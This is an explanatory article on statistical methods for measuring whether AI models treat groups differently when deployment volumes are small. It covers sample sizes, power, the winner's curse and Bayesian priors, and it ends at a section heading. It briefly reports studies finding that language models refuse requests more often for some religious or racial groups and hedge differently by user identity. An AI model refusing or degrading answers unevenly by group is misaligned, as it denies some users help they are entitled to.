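# Detecting disparate model behavior when deployment volumes are too small for conventional tests

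## What does it mean for a model to treat groups differently, and what counts as low volume?

A bias evaluation measures disparities, meaning differences in how an AI model treats different groups of people or how well it works for them. The usual method is to split the model's results by group (by sex, race or age, for instance) and calculate the same figure for each. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls this a disaggregated evaluation. An overall average can hide disparities. In one of the paper's examples, a system is right about all 90 people in one group and wrong about all 10 in another, but its overall accuracy is still 90%. Researchers who evaluated five commercial speech-recognition systems by group found much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers.

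Statistical tests for disparity work best with thousands of cases, but many organisations that use a model have far fewer. A deployment is one organisation's use of a model for one purpose, and its deployment volume is the number of real cases it handles in a stated period. A small employer or rural clinic may handle a few hundred cases a year. A conventional test on so few cases will often miss even a large disparity, so the organisation must either skip the evaluation or use another method.

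A hypothetical employer uses an AI screener to decide which job applicants advance to an interview. In one year, the screener handles 200 applicants. It advances 64 of the 160 in group A and 10 of the 40 in group B.

### Disparities in decisions, errors and text

The simplest disparities are in decisions. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, here 40% for group A and 25% for group B. The selection-rate gap is the difference between these rates, 15 percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, here 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625. At group A's rate, 16 applicants from group B would have advanced instead of 10.

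With so few people, a few decisions can change the impact ratio a lot. If three more group B applicants had advanced that year, the group's rate would have been 13 out of 40, or 32.5%, and the ratio would have risen from below 0.8 to 0.81. According to Kaye and Stern (2025) in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a handbook chapter for judges, US enforcement agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

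The gap and the ratio can give quite different impressions of the same facts. Kaye and Stern describe a procedure that selects 5% of men and 1% of women. The gap is only 4 points, but a woman's chance of selection is a fifth of a man's. If we compare rejection rates instead, 99% for women against 95% for men, the ratio is 1.04, which sounds harmless. The odds ratio avoids this problem because switching from selections to rejections only inverts it. For the employer, the odds of advancing are 10 to 30 in group B and 64 to 96 in group A. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.5, and counting rejections gives 2. However, few people have an intuitive sense of what an odds ratio means. An evaluator who picks the measure after seeing the data can make the same decisions look serious or trivial.

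None of these figures shows why a gap exists. In another of Kaye and Stern's examples, a university admits 44% of its male applicants and 33% of its female applicants. Of its two colleges, engineering admits half of the applicants of each sex and business admits a quarter. The whole gap arises because most of the women applied to business. The employer's 15-point gap could come from how the screener handles group B, or from group B applying more often for jobs with few openings.

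Measuring disparities in errors requires comparing the model's decisions with the truth. The true positive rate is the share of people meriting the favourable decision who receive it, which for the screener is the share of capable applicants it advances. A gap in this rate means that the screener rejects capable applicants from one group more often than those from the other. The selection-rate gap can be calculated from decisions and group labels alone. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) points out that calculating the gap in true positive rates requires knowing which applicants were capable. Employers seldom know this, because they see how the people they hire perform but never learn how the people they rejected would have done. Even the outcomes they see may mislead, for instance if supervisors rate one group unfairly. Barocas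 and colleagues warn that when the labels treated as true are wrong and nobody can identify how, an evaluation's results are meaningless however careful its design.

A model that writes text can also treat people differently without making any decision about them. It may refuse one group's requests more often, or give that group worse or colder answers. Refusals are the easiest of these to count. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the refusal rate as the number of refusals divided by the total number of refusals, partial refusals and full answers. It compares harmful requests by the group they are about, and found that models refused most often when that group was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. This doesn't show that models refuse Muslim users more often. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) comes closer to measuring disparity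 between users. It examined 706 prompts that Google's Gemma-3-12B model sometimes answered and sometimes refused, and found that refusal rates on them differed significantly with the race the user stated.

A model can refuse every group equally often and still treat them differently. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, put 30 requests for career advice to two older models, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B. They sent each request eight times, changing only a short self-description that gave the user's age, gender and nationality. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 hedged more (with words such as "might" and "could") when the user was a younger man, and the emotional tone of Llama's answers varied more across identities. The researchers measured all this by matching words against fixed lists, so they needed no true outcomes. But a count of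 hedging words is only a rough stand-in for how a person would experience the advice, and checking whether the advice was equally correct for everyone would have required a standard of correctness. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that the quality of models' output does vary with the user's identity, whether the user states it or the model infers it.

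Every measure in the table below requires a group label for each case. Only some also require the truth about each case.

| Disparity | Figure to compare between groups | Requires true outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap, impact ratio | Share who receive the favourable decision | No |
| Gap in true positive rates | Share of deserving people who receive it | Yes, including for people the model rejected |
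| Gap in precision | Share of favourable decisions that prove right | Yes, but only for people the model selected |
| Refusal gap | Share of requests the model refuses | No |
| Tone gap | Hedging, politeness or sentiment in the text | No |
| Gap in answer quality | Share of answers that are correct | Yes, in the form of reference answers |

### What happened and what the model tends to do

Among the employer's 200 applicants, group B's advancement rate was 15 points lower, and the employer needs no statistical test to establish that. Whether the screener would keep advancing group B less often if similar applicants kept arriving is a separate question. Barocas and colleagues draw this distinction between disparities that a specific set of people experienced and disparities that a system may generally cause. Journalists at ProPublica studied the first kind when they examined the risk scores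 that a program called COMPAS had given to particular defendants. To study the second kind, an evaluator has to infer how the system tends to behave from a limited record.

The obstacle is sampling error, the luck of which cases turn up. Suppose the screener has no disparity and in the long run advances 37% of each group, the overall rate in the employer's data. In an average year, about 15 of 40 group B applicants would then advance, but 12 in one year and 18 in another would be unremarkable. This calculation treats the applicants as if they had been drawn at random from a larger population, which they were not. Kaye and Stern note that calculations outside random samples and randomised experiments generally rely on an analogy of this kind, and that the analogy may need examining.

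A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that applicants in both groups have the same chance of advancing. The p-value is the probability of a disparity at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. For the employer, the standard test, which approximates chance variation with the bell-shaped normal curve, gives a p-value of about 0.08. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small samples, doesn't use this approximation. If the 74 favourable decisions were dealt at random among the 200 applicants, ten or fewer would land in group B in 5.6% of deals. Adding the results in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely brings the p-value to about 0.10. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less, so neither result is significant.

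The employer's p-value of 0.08 is calculated by assuming that chance alone produced the gap, so it cannot also be the probability that this assumption is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) use the same figure to illustrate this mistake in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A p-value above 0.05 also doesn't show that the screener is even-handed, because the long-run gap that best fits the employer's data is 15 points, and zero fits much less well. A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

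A confidence interval is more informative because it gives a range of disparities reasonably compatible with the data. The employer's 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to 30.4 points, so the screener might have no disparity, or it might advance group B at a rate 30 points below group A's. The 95% means that, over many valid uses, 95% of the intervals the method produces contain the true value. It is not the probability that this particular interval does.

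Power is the probability that a test detects a disparity of a given size if it exists. Suppose the screener's long-run selection rates are 40% and 25%, and that 160 and 40 applicants arrive every year. A test at the 0.05 level would fail to detect this serious and permanent disparity in more than half of those years. Kaye and Stern write that when power is this low, a non-significant result is better described as "inconclusive rather than negative".

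Bayesian methods directly estimate how probable it is that the screener disfavours group B. Before looking at the data, the analyst must choose a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible selection rates. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data to produce updated probabilities, called the posterior. If the analyst starts by treating every selection rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each group, the posterior probability that group B's long-run rate is below group A's is about 96%. An analyst who starts out believing that most screeners have little or no disparity will get a lower figure from the same 200 cases. The choice of prior matters a good deal with only 40 people in group B, but would hardly matter with 40,000.

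### Three kinds of scarcity

"Low volume" can mean that a deployment has few cases overall, few cases from one group, or few cases with known outcomes. A clinic that uses a model for 30 patients a year has few cases overall, so every figure it calculates will be uncertain. It will also struggle to check the assumptions behind its method. Kaye and Stern list this problem, along with low power, among the real difficulties of small samples.

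The employer's main problem is that group B is small. Its 40 people account for about three quarters of the statistical uncertainty (the variance) in the selection-rate gap. With ten times as many group A applicants and the same selection rates, the margin of error on the gap would have shrunk only from 15.4 points to 13.6. Adding 40 applicants to group B would have reduced it to 12.2. A large total sample can therefore still contain too little data to compare groups. The shortage gets worse when an evaluator looks at combinations of characteristics, such as women within group B. Gender Shades, a study of software that classifies faces by gender, had to build a new image collection because women with darker skin made up only 7.4% of one existing collection and 4.4% of another, as Barocas and colleagues recount.

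Known outcomes can be scarce even when there are many cases. Kaye and Stern describe a home pregnancy test that its manufacturer advertised as 99.5% accurate, based on 200 results with one error. Only two of the 200 women were not pregnant, so the company had almost no data on how often the test wrongly reports a pregnancy. The employer has a similar problem with true positive rates. If 16 of its 40 group B applicants could do the job, the group's true positive rate would depend only on those 16, and the employer could not identify all of them. In Singh and colleagues' example of a model that predicts income, testing for a gap in true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many cases as testing for a gap in selection rates.

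These figures describe one deployment, which may be a tiny part of the model's total volume. Suppose the screener's vendor sells the same model to 1,000 employers, each with 200 applicants in the same proportions. The model then makes 200,000 decisions a year, 40,000 of them about people in group B. If the selection rates were the same everywhere, the six group B applicants who lose out at one employer would become 6,000 across all 1,000, and the margin of error on the gap would fall to about half a point. Several weak results can also provide strong evidence when combined. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each produce a p-value of 0.10. None is significant alone, but a standard formula for combining them gives a p-value of 0.01.

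No single employer sees those combined records, though, and combining them can mislead if the deployments differ. One employer may set a stricter cut-off than another or recruit for different jobs. The university's two colleges each treated men and women identically, but adding their figures together produced a gap of 11 points.

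## How large a disparity can a small sample reveal?

An employer with only its own records can still calculate how large a disparity those records could reveal. The calculation starts from the standard error, which measures how far a measured gap typically differs from the long-run gap by chance. For the employer's groups of 160 and 40 applicants, the standard error is about 8 points, so a screener with a long-run gap of 15 points could easily produce a gap of 7 points one year and 23 the next.

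### How many cases a test needs

A test at the 0.05 level flags a gap that is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the screener has a true gap, the measured gaps scatter around it, and 80% of them are larger than the true gap minus 0.84 standard errors. The test therefore has 80% power when the true gap equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, Singh and colleagues can solve for that number:

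n = (a + b)² × [σ₁² / q + σ₂² / (1 − q)] / (τ − t)²

- n is the total number of cases in both groups.
- a is 1.96 for a significance level of 0.05, and b is 0.84 for 80% power.
- σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of a single case in each group. For a selection rate r, the variance is r(1 − r).
- q is group 1's share of the cases.
- τ is the true gap that the evaluator wants to be able to detect.
- t is the largest gap that the evaluator will tolerate, often zero.

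For the employer, τ is 0.15 and t is zero. The variance is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 in group A and 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 in group B, and group A supplies 80% of the applicants. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.30 + 0.94) / 0.0225, or about 432 applicants, including 86 from group B. At 200 applicants a year, the employer would need more than two years of records.

The z-test behind the employer's p-value of 0.08 has about 41% power to detect a true 15-point gap with one year's records. It calculates the standard error as if both groups shared one selection rate, which makes it slightly stricter than the formula, so reaching 80% power would take about 485 applicants instead of the formula's 432. The minimum detectable disparity at 200 applicants is about 23 points. Group B's selection rate would have to be as low as 17%, less than half of group A's, for the employer to have an 80% chance of detecting the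 disparity in a given year.

Detecting smaller disparities takes far more data because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Detecting a true gap of 5 points would take about 4,500 applicants, or more than 22 years of records. Setting a tolerance also raises the number of applicants needed. If the employer accepts gaps of up to 5 points, showing that a true 15-point gap exceeds this limit takes about 970 applicants.

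The number of cases needed also depends on the mix of groups. Even with an unlimited number of group A applicants, the employer would need at least 66 from group B to detect the 15-point gap. The most efficient sample allocates cases in proportion to each group's standard deviation (σ), which here means a split of 53% to 47% and only 298 applicants. An employer can't choose who applies, but an outside auditor can often choose the mix of test cases. In Singh and colleagues' income example, 855 cases are enough to detect a 9-point gap in positive predictions between Black and white people if almost half of the cases are Black people. Black people made up only 7% of the data, and a sample with that mix would need roughly 3,400 cases.

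True positive rates require larger samples because only people who merit the favourable decision count towards them. The variance of a true positive rate T is T(1 − T) / P, where P is the share of the group who merit the decision. If 40% of the applicants in each group are capable, and the screener advances 75% of them in group A and 60% in group B, the employer would need about 1,250 applicants to detect the gap, nearly three times as many as for a selection-rate gap of the same size. The factor in Singh and colleagues' example is only 1.6 (1,379 cases against 855) because their true-positive gap was 11 points and their selection-rate gap was 9, and larger gaps are easier to detect. For gaps of equal size, the factor would be more than two.

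Tests based on other measures need samples at least as large. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) simulated tests for gaps in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. With 1,000 cases split evenly between two groups, the test reached 80% power only when the true gap was at least 0.1. Reaching that power for a gap of 0.05 often required well over 2,000 cases. When one group made up 90% of the sample, power to detect even a gap of 0.1 was still low with 2,000 cases.

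All these calculations assume that cases are independent. A set of 1,000 X-rays from 200 patients provides less information than 1,000 X-rays from 1,000 patients. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found that, for chest X-ray models, accounting for repeated images of the same patient typically more than doubled the gap expected by chance in false positive rates (the share of images without a finding that a model wrongly flags). The independence assumption also fails when an employer counts one person's repeat applications as coming from separate people.

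### When a group has only a handful of cases

The sample-size formula relies on the normal curve, which fits very small counts poorly because rates calculated from them change in large steps. *Beyond "Biased or Not"* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) simulated a model that made errors equally often in two groups, one of which had 10 of the 1,000 people. The middle 90% of the measured gaps in false positive rates ran from −11.5 to 18.8 points. Only seven of the ten people could receive a false positive, so one false positive changed the group's rate by 14 points.

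Large-sample tests can raise far too many false alarms when subgroups are small. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports simulations of one such test on subgroups of 25 cases with no true gap. The test flagged a gap in 60.6% of runs, about double the 29.2% that its approximation predicted.

The employer's gap was also not significant under Fisher's exact test, which avoids the z-test's approximation. If nine group B applicants had advanced instead of ten, the gap would have been significant under both tests, with p-values of 0.044 for Fisher's test and 0.040 for the z-test. An evaluator who reports only whether a result is significant would then have reached the opposite conclusion, even though the evidence would hardly have changed. Because applicants are counted in whole numbers, Fisher's test usually raises false alarms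 in fewer than 5% of cases, which slightly reduces its power.

Some groups are so small that no result could be statistically significant. Suppose the employer knows from long experience that 40% of applicants normally advance, and the screener rejects all five applicants from a small group. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, which is above the 0.05 threshold even though the screener rejected everyone. Six rejections out of six would fall below the threshold, at 0.047. If only 10% of applicants normally advanced, it would take 29 rejections in a row. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) maps this boundary for groups of different sizes.

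Choi and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for evaluators who can't collect more cases. The evaluator draws many new samples at random from the existing one, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the result varies between them. This works poorly for the group of five because every new sample would also contain five rejections, so the bootstrap would put the group's selection rate at exactly 0%, with no uncertainty. An exact calculation shows that the true rate could be as high as 45%. For differences between two rates, Choi and colleagues instead use an interval developed by Robert Newcombe, which works better in small samples. For the employer's gap, it runs from −1.8 to 28.3 points, compared with −0.4 to 30.4 for the standard interval.

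A related problem arises when an evaluator looks for a rare harm and finds none. Suppose a clinic's model has handled 30 patients without a dangerous error. If the true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three. With 30 cases, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 cases without an error.

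The rule also applies to comparisons between groups. If the employer's screener never produced a certain kind of error in a year, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 2% for group A and 7% for group B. Zero observed errors in both groups would therefore be compatible with a serious problem that affects only group B.

### Power in a simulated hospital audit

Even a large audit can have too few cases in some subgroups. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 medical prediction tasks and compared the models' errors by 15 characteristics, such as race, income and insurance, and by three combinations of them. The 78 resulting subgroups had a median of 308 patients in the test data. Fifty-four had fewer than 500, and the smallest, Black uninsured patients, had 30.

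Roy and colleagues measured disparity as the larger of two gaps, in true positive rates or in false positive rates. Their table lists the minimum detectable gap they calculated and the power to detect a true gap of 5 points.

| Patients per group | Power to detect a 5-point gap | Stated minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9% | 6.5 points |
| 1,000 | 15% | 4.6 points |
| 2,000 | 26% | 3.2 points |
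| 4,000 | 45% | 2.3 points |
| 8,000 | 73% | 1.6 points |
| 12,000 | 88% | 1.3 points |

The paper's text gives roughly 8,000 patients per group as the sample size for 80% power, but its table shows only 73% power at that size. Interpolating between the table's last two rows gives a sample size nearer 9,500 per group.

The last two columns also contradict each other. With 1,000 patients per group, the stated minimum detectable gap is 4.6 points, but power to detect a 5-point gap is only 15%. The power column implies a minimum of about 15 points. Singh and colleagues' formula suggests that the power column is closer to the truth. Under that formula, detecting the difference between true positive rates of 30% and 25% requires about 1,250 people with the disease in each group. Between 17% and 38% of patients in the simulated data had the disease, so each group would need roughly 3,300 to 7,300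 patients.

Roy and colleagues also calculate a separate minimum for each characteristic, as 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / m), where m is the number of patients with the disease in the smallest subgroup. The formula assumes an underlying rate of 30% for every comparison and treats both groups as if they were as small as the smallest one. For two combinations of characteristics, it gives minimums of 102 and 298 percentage points, although no gap between two rates can exceed 100. Other minimums also appear too high, since seven characteristics had average gaps below their stated minimums but statistically significant gaps in all 16 tasks. Roy and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing a minimum detectable gap beside each result, but an evaluator should calculate it from the actual size of both groups, using an exact method or simulation when the counts are small.

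### Why "not significant" does not mean "fair"

In the same audit, the gap between age groups averaged 11 points but was not significant in any of the 16 tasks. Roy and colleagues warn against concluding that the models treated all ages alike. A test that finds no significant disparity can mean that none exists, that the evaluator looked for the wrong thing, or that the groups were too small, and the output is the same in each case.

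Confidence intervals help only if evaluators read them correctly. Choi and colleagues tested a model that predicted which students would graduate, and found a 6.3-point gap in false positive rates between women and men, with an interval from −2.8 to 15.3. They stress that a non-significant result is an absence of evidence, but they also suggest that a wide interval containing zero might justify cautiously calling a model fair. That suggestion goes too far, because the interval also contains a gap of 15 points and the data give no reason to choose zero over it.

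One remedy is to publish the critical value, the smallest measured gap that would have been significant. Lotfinia and colleagues did this for 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of two hospitals, they found no significant difference between race groups in how well any model ranked images. The median critical values were 0.082 and 0.065 on the AUC scale, so a measured gap of 0.05 would usually not have been significant. When they also separated patients by age and type of X-ray, the groups shrank and the median critical value rose to 0.143. The models may well rank images with similar accuracy for every race, but the study can't rule out moderate differences.

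A test's critical value, the smallest measured gap it flags, is smaller than its minimum detectable disparity, the smallest true gap it can reliably detect. The employer's test flags measured gaps of about 17 points or more, but if the true gap were 17 points, the measured gap would fall below that threshold in about half of all years. The true gap has to be 23 points for the test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of flagging the gap in a given year.

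*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score called the significant excess, which is the distance between zero and the nearer end of the confidence interval. If the interval contains zero, the score is zero. This prevents developers from retraining a model to remove a gap that may be noise. But the employer's score would be zero despite its 15-point gap, and a screener shown to be even-handed across 100,000 applicants could also score zero. Readers need to see the interval with the score to distinguish these cases.

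To show that a model is fair, an evaluator can reverse the test. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal audits might start from the hypothesis that the model is unfair and require evidence to disprove it. If the employer's screener really advances 40% of both groups, showing that group B's disadvantage is smaller than 10 percentage points would take nearly 1,180 applicants by the same formula, or almost six years of records. Small deployments will rarely be able to prove fairness this way.

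### Why significant gaps look larger than they are

If the employer's test flags a disparity, its estimate of the gap is probably too high. A true gap of 15 points is below the 17-point threshold, so it can reach significance only in years when the observed gap happens to be larger than the true one. Statisticians call this overestimation the winner's curse. The table below shows approximate results for an employer with 160 and 40 applicants, if 40% of group A advances in the long run.

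| True gap | Chance that the test flags a gap that year | Average size of the flagged gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 20 points |
| 5 points | 9% | 21 points |
| 10 points | 20% | 21 points |
| 15 points | 41% | 22 points |
| 20 points | 68% | 24 points |
| 25 points | 89% | 26 points |

Statistically significant estimates are almost the same size whatever the true gap is. An employer that measures a significant gap of 21 points can't tell from the estimate alone whether the true gap is 5 points or 20. If it is 5, the estimate is about four times too high, and roughly 6% of significant estimates would wrongly show group B as favoured.

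Statistically significant results exaggerate the true effect more as power falls. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) finds that significant results in medical trials overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9 when power is 13%. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes an earlier simulation by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin in which power was only 6%. Significant results overstated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds the same pattern in comparisons of AI classifiers on small test sets.

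People often wrongly assume that if an effect was strong enough to show up in a small, noisy study, it must be very strong. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) discusses this fallacy with an example in which power is 40%, almost the same as the employer's.

Exaggerated estimates can also make the next evaluation too small. If the employer's true gap is 15 points but it plans a follow-up around a measured gap of 22, the formula will give a sample size of about 170 applicants instead of the 432 it needs. The employer would probably find no significant gap in the follow-up and might conclude that the disparity had disappeared or had never existed.

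### What happens when an evaluator checks many subgroups

An evaluator who tests 20 subgroups at the 0.05 level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if no disparities exist and the tests are independent. With 78 subgroups, as in the simulated hospital audit, the evaluator should expect about four false alarms.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value would have to be below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it would reduce the employer's power to detect a true gap of 15 points from 41% to about 8%, and 80% power would require more than 800 applicants. Because lower power means more exaggeration, *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) warns that such corrections also make the winner's curse worse.

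Roy and colleagues use a milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, as do Lotfinia and colleagues. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, usually to 5%. The evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value has a threshold of 0.0025, the second 0.005 and the third 0.0075. The evaluator then flags the largest p-value that is within its threshold, along with every smaller one. If the two smallest are 0.004 and 0.0045 and no larger one is within its threshold, the procedure flags both, while Bonferroni's correction flags neither.

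Evaluators can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which few comparisons matter most, though this leaves others unexamined. Roy and colleagues planned tests for their 15 single characteristics but not for the three combinations. The combinations had the largest gaps in the audit, up to 70 points on average, but they have no p-values.

Disparity across many groups is often summarised as the difference between the best and worst group. This difference can't be negative, so chance pushes it above zero even when a model treats every group equally. If a screener advances 37% of every group in the long run, and each of ten groups has 40 applicants a year, the highest and lowest selection rates in a year will typically differ by about 23 points, and the impact ratio will be roughly 0.5. Lotfinia and colleagues estimated this effect by resampling patients in a way that removed any real difference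 between groups. In one hospital, the median gap in AUC between the best and worst race groups was 0.060, and chance alone would produce a gap of 0.046. The gap in false positive rates was 11.8 points against an expected 3.8, which is much harder to explain by chance.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that six common summaries of disparity across groups all have this upward bias. For one of them, the variance between groups, they derive its exact size:

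average measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors

In the example of ten equal groups, the true variance is zero, but sampling error alone would give the selection rates a standard deviation of 7.6 points. The bias also distorts comparisons between attributes. A model can appear to discriminate more by language than by age just because the data contain more languages, each with fewer people.

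Given the formula, an obvious correction is to estimate the sampling error and subtract it. Lum and colleagues show that this works for a single estimate but fails for a bootstrap interval around it, because resampling adds more noise. They simulated 100 groups of about 50 people with no true differences, and none of the 95% intervals from the corrected estimate contained the true value of zero. After they also subtracted the bootstrap's noise, more than 99% did. When the groups did differ, this second subtraction raised coverage from 60–68% to 93–95%.

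They then tested a model that predicts income from US census records. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities in true positive rates by race and by age, but with both corrections, the intervals included zero. The full dataset had almost 49,000 people, but the oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data and the smallest racial group 0.9%.

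## What can Bayesian estimates and pooling across groups recover?

The employer's significance test has only two possible results, and with 200 applicants a year it would miss a true 15-point gap more than half the time. A Bayesian estimate uses the same 200 cases but gives a probability for every possible size of gap. It can't extract information that the records don't contain, but it can add information from elsewhere, through the prior or the results of other groups, so its quality depends on what the analyst adds.

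### One employer, three priors

The usual Bayesian model for a selection rate starts from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the rates from 0 to 100%. *Not All Claims are Created Equal*, a guide to testing hypotheses about language models, lists it as the standard choice for yes-or-no outcomes. (*Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) also covers other kinds of data.) Updating the curve takes only addition. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and s of n applicants advance, the posterior is:

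Beta(a + s, b + n − s)

The flat prior is Beta(1, 1), which is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary rejection to each group. The posteriors are then Beta(65, 97) for group A and Beta(11, 31) for group B. To compare the groups, a computer draws a random rate from each posterior, subtracts B's from A's, and repeats this many thousands of times. Group B's rate is lower in about 96% of the draws, the figure given earlier, and lower by more than 5 points in about 87%. The middle 95% of the differences run from −2 to 28 points. This range is a 95% credible interval, meaning that, given the prior and the model, it has a 95% probability of containing the true gap.

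The 96% figure is no stronger as evidence than the p-value of 0.08. The remaining 4% is half the p-value, because both calculations use the same data and the flat prior adds very little. But the Bayesian estimate lets the employer answer more useful questions, such as how likely the gap is to exceed 5 points. A p-value can't show that probability, which matters more when the employer is deciding whether to pay someone to reread the rejected applications.

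A flat prior is also less neutral than it sounds. Because it treats every pair of selection rates as equally likely, it implies a 64% chance, before any data arrive, that the two groups' rates differ by more than 20 points. An analyst who believes that most screeners have small disparities can put a prior on the gap itself. One sceptical choice is a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, which implies a 95% chance that the gap is within 10 points of zero. The best estimate is then a fraction of the observed gap:

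best estimate = observed gap × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the prior's standard deviation and s is the standard error of the observed gap. For the employer, this gives 15 × 25 / (25 + 62), or 4.3 points.

| Prior | Best estimate of the gap | 95% credible interval | Chance that group B's rate is lower | Chance that it is lower by more than 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on each selection rate | 14 points | −2 to 28 | 96% | 87% |
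| Normal on the gap, standard deviation 10 points | 9 points | −3 to 21 | 93% | 75% |
| Normal on the gap, standard deviation 5 points | 4 points | −4 to 13 | 85% | 44% |

The most sceptical of these priors has as much influence as adding records of about 500 applicants with no gap. It reduces the chance of a gap above 5 points from 87% to below 50% for the same employer records. The analyst should therefore choose the prior before seeing the results, publish it with the reasons, and show the results under other reasonable priors. With five years of records at the same selection rates, even the sceptical prior would give a 96% chance that the gap exceeds 5 points.

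Bayesian intervals can work well in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated 80,000 language model evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each. Intervals based on the normal curve contained the true score less often than their stated rate, while Bayesian intervals and Wilson intervals (a non-Bayesian method for small samples) came close to that rate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) prefers non-Bayesian methods overall, but acknowledges that one of its own recommendations for intervals is evidence for Bayesian ones.

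That reliability depends on the prior being realistic. If the employer's true gap were 15 points, the 95% interval from the sceptical prior would contain it in only about one year in seven. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) objects that Bayesian models may measure fairness more accurately but don't allow the same statistical and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval. The objection has some force here, because an employer could make its reported disparity smaller by choosing a narrower prior, while a valid confidence interval has the same error rate whatever the true gap is.

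### A test that adapts to the size of the group

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, combines a conventional test with a Bayesian one. The method sorts people into four cells by whether they belong to the group and whether they received the favourable decision. If every cell has at least 30 people, it applies a Wald test, a large-sample test similar to the employer's z-test. Otherwise, it uses a Dirichlet-multinomial model. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two categories. The default prior adds one imaginary person to each cell. The method then draws many sets of cell probabilities from the posterior and calculates the gap in each. If the 95% credible interval of these gaps excludes zero, it reports a violation.

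The employer's smallest cell contains the 10 group B applicants who advanced, so the Bayesian version applies. With the default prior, it gives the same result as the flat priors above, an interval from −2 to 28 points and no violation. As with the earlier tests, one fewer group B applicant advancing would have changed the result to a violation, although the probability that group B's rate is lower would have risen only from 96% to 98%.

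Some groups, like the five rejected applicants in the previous section, are too small for the test ever to report a violation. Ferrara (2026), the method's lead developer, calls this range of sizes the "no-power zone" in the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. The boundary depends on the overall rejection rate. In a group of 10, the test reports a violation only if at least 6 people are rejected when the overall rate is 30%, 8 when it is 40% and 9 when it is 50%. When the overall rate is 90%, the test can report a violation only if the group has at least 35 members, all of them rejected. The simpler calculation in the previous section gave 29, but this test needs more because it also checks for gaps in the opposite direction. If the employer's group B had only 10 members and group A's rejection rate were known to be 60%, the test would report a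 disadvantage only if the screener rejected all ten.

A result from US census data shows why the test changes methods for small groups. A model that predicted high incomes was tested on two girls under 18 whose recorded race was "Other". The Wald interval for their gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a group of two. The bootstrap gave the same interval, because both methods treat a group with identical predictions as having no uncertainty. With the flat prior, the interval ran from −19.0 to 48.8 points, and with a weak prior based on the training data it ran from −24.0 to 1.4.

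Almost all the information in the last of these intervals came from the prior, which reflected how often people in each group had high incomes in the training data. Using that prior effectively assumes that the model will reproduce the historical pattern, so an auditor who wants to know whether the model departs from that pattern, or makes it worse, should be wary of using it.

The paper also compares its test with a fixed rule that flags any gap above 10 points, using four datasets that cover census incomes, COMPAS risk scores, German loan applicants and Portuguese school pupils. Each dataset was split at random into training and test data 20 times. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the fixed rule reported a violation in about half of the splits, while the new test gave the same answer every time. For one large group in the census data, the new test detected a gap that was too small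 for the fixed rule to flag. These results show that the new test is more consistent, but they don't show how often it was right, because the true disparities were unknown.

### How a rare combination draws on its components

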